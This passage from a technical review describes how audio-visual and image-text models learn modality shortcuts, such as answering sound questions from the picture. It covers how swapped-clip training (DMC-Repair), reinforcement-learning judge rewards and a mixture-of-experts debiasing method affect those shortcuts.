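On 65 groups of questions about sound, the index was 0.48 for Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.50 for HumanOmniV2 (a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Omni), and 0.55 for the unrelated MiniCPM-o-2.6. On questions about the picture, where the index should be 1, it was between 0.72 and 0.80. The models therefore used the right modality more for questions about the picture than for questions about sound.

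### Rewards that leave the shortcut in place

Reinforcement learning did not correct this. With natural clips, an answer based on the picture usually earns the same reward as one based on the sound. Ma and Lin tested six versions of GRPO, four of which added a reward from a judge model. The judges scored the model's description of the picture and sound, or tried to answer the question from that description.

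Three of the four judge rewards increased the image effect, and the result for the fourth was inconclusive. One judge credited visual descriptions about three times as often as sound descriptions, although both counted equally in the reward. GRPO without a judge also increased the image effect, by about twice as much as the sound effect.

The sixth version mixed swapped clips into the training data, but this lowered the index by only 0.02. Adding constructed examples to training can therefore have little effect. The experiment does not show whether the training method, the proportion of swapped clips or the short run of 1,000 steps was responsible.

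### Training on the swapped combinations

Ma and Lin's DMC-Repair trains the model on these combinations, labeling questions about sound by the soundtrack and questions about the picture by the picture. Whether the picture and sound come from the same clip does not predict the answer. The training data include both types of question, so the model cannot succeed by always ignoring the picture.

The loss compares the correct answer with the other clip's answer:

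loss = max(0, 1 − (score of the correct answer − score of the other answer))

An answer's score is the average log-probability of its tokens. The loss is zero once the correct answer scores at least 1 higher than the wrong one, so training concentrates on combinations where the correct answer's lead is smaller or the wrong answer scores higher. Ma and Lin used 6,176 examples, built from 2,036 pairs of clips.

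On 128 groups of questions reserved for the final test, the index fell from 0.559 to 0.224, a reduction of 59.9%. When the picture and sound disagreed, the share of written answers that followed the sound rose by 13.7 percentage points. The index fell by about half in MiniCPM-o-2.6. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the improvement also carried over to a dataset of everyday sounds and lasted through 8,274 more steps of reinforcement learning.

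Ma and Lin also changed the training examples to find out which features mattered. These runs trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole language model. The last column shows results for clips where picture and sound disagree, with unreadable answers counted as failures.

| Training examples | Shortcut Index | Answers that follow the sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 42.8% |
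| All four combinations | 0.21 | 61.3% |
| Both originals and one swap | 0.28 | 45.1% |
| All four, with swaps labelled as mismatches | 0.42 | 33.6% |
| One modality removed instead of swapped | 0.40 | 43.8% |

Removing a modality was much less effective than swapping it, because a missing picture does not contradict the sound. Part of the difference in the last column comes from unreadable answers, which were more common in the three reduced versions. When Ma and Lin excluded those answers, training on all four combinations still led by 12 to 16 points.

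An earlier run used only the original clips, which contain no conflicts between modalities. It reduced the index about a third as much as training on all four combinations did, so even training without conflicts can shift the model's preferences a little. However, the written answers followed the sound no more often than before training.

### Why weights cannot supply a missing combination

Suppose a training set has 50 clips that show and play a cello and 50 that show and play a trumpet. One model names the instrument it hears and another names the instrument it sees, with equal confidence. Their losses are the same on every clip:

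ℓ(f_sound(xᵢ), yᵢ) = ℓ(f_picture(xᵢ), yᵢ) for every i

If two models have the same loss on each training example, multiplying both losses by any weight wᵢ leaves them equal, so their weighted averages are equal too. This holds for group weights, for weights from any bias-only model and for weights based on the contribution of the image. Weights can still change how training proceeds and therefore which of the two models it reaches, but the weighted loss is no lower for the model that uses the audio.

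A clip with a cello on screen and a trumpet playing would distinguish reliance on the image from reliance on the sound, and a larger weight could make that clip count for more. Real collections may contain a few such clips, such as those where a musician plays off screen. But if there are very few, large weights would make the model depend on the details of those particular recordings. Researchers then have to collect or construct more examples. For VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues collected them by having people choose new images.

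### The limits of constructed examples

Swapping works for sound and pictures because many questions clearly concern only one of them. A question such as "Is the cello in the video always playing?" depends on both, so Ma and Lin have no correct answer for its swapped versions and train only on the originals. Most of VQA has the same problem. If the picture for "What sport field is in the background?" is replaced, someone has to look at the new one to find the answer.

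The method also needs pairs of clips that share a question but have different answers. When Ma and Lin built their main test from yes/no questions, only 387 of 2,521 questions had at least two clips for each answer. They have not yet extended the method to open-ended answers. Their tests of the index also paired sound with a single image, so those tests do not show how well the repair works on video, where a swap may leave movement and sound visibly out of sync.

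The repair is incomplete even on the questions it suits. In the run with all four combinations in the table above, 30.5% of answers still followed the picture when it disagreed with the sound. In one example, the repaired model described a violin melody correctly but still answered from the picture.

*Beyond Spurious Signals* (Wu, Huang and Wu, 2025) addresses text and image biases together in detecting sarcasm and sentiment in posts with pictures. In the sarcasm data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs often appear in sarcastic posts, so a model can learn to treat them as signs of sarcasm. The method uses examples constructed by a multimodal model, although automatic construction can introduce errors of its own.

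The method masks the parts of the text or picture that carry the main meaning and keeps the background. One copy of the model, the text expert, trains on the original posts and also learns to give the wrong label when it receives only the remaining text. A second copy, the image expert, does the same with the remaining parts of pictures, and a third copy trains normally. A separate network, the router, selects which experts contribute to each answer.

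With Qwen2-VL, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.4% on sarcasm and from 69.8% to 72.1% on sentiment, but both training and use took about three times the resources of the ordinary model. These are ordinary test sets, so the gains do not directly measure resistance to shortcuts. The router also performed poorly, recognising only 13.3% of the sarcasm examples that needed the text expert and 6.5% of those that needed the image expert.

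An ideal router would have raised accuracy on sarcasm to 92.4%, but Wu and colleagues define the ideal choice using the correct label, which no router has in practice. Each expert's constructed examples contain only one modality, so they can train it to rely less on a word or an object, but not on a combination such as the word "sport" and a racket.
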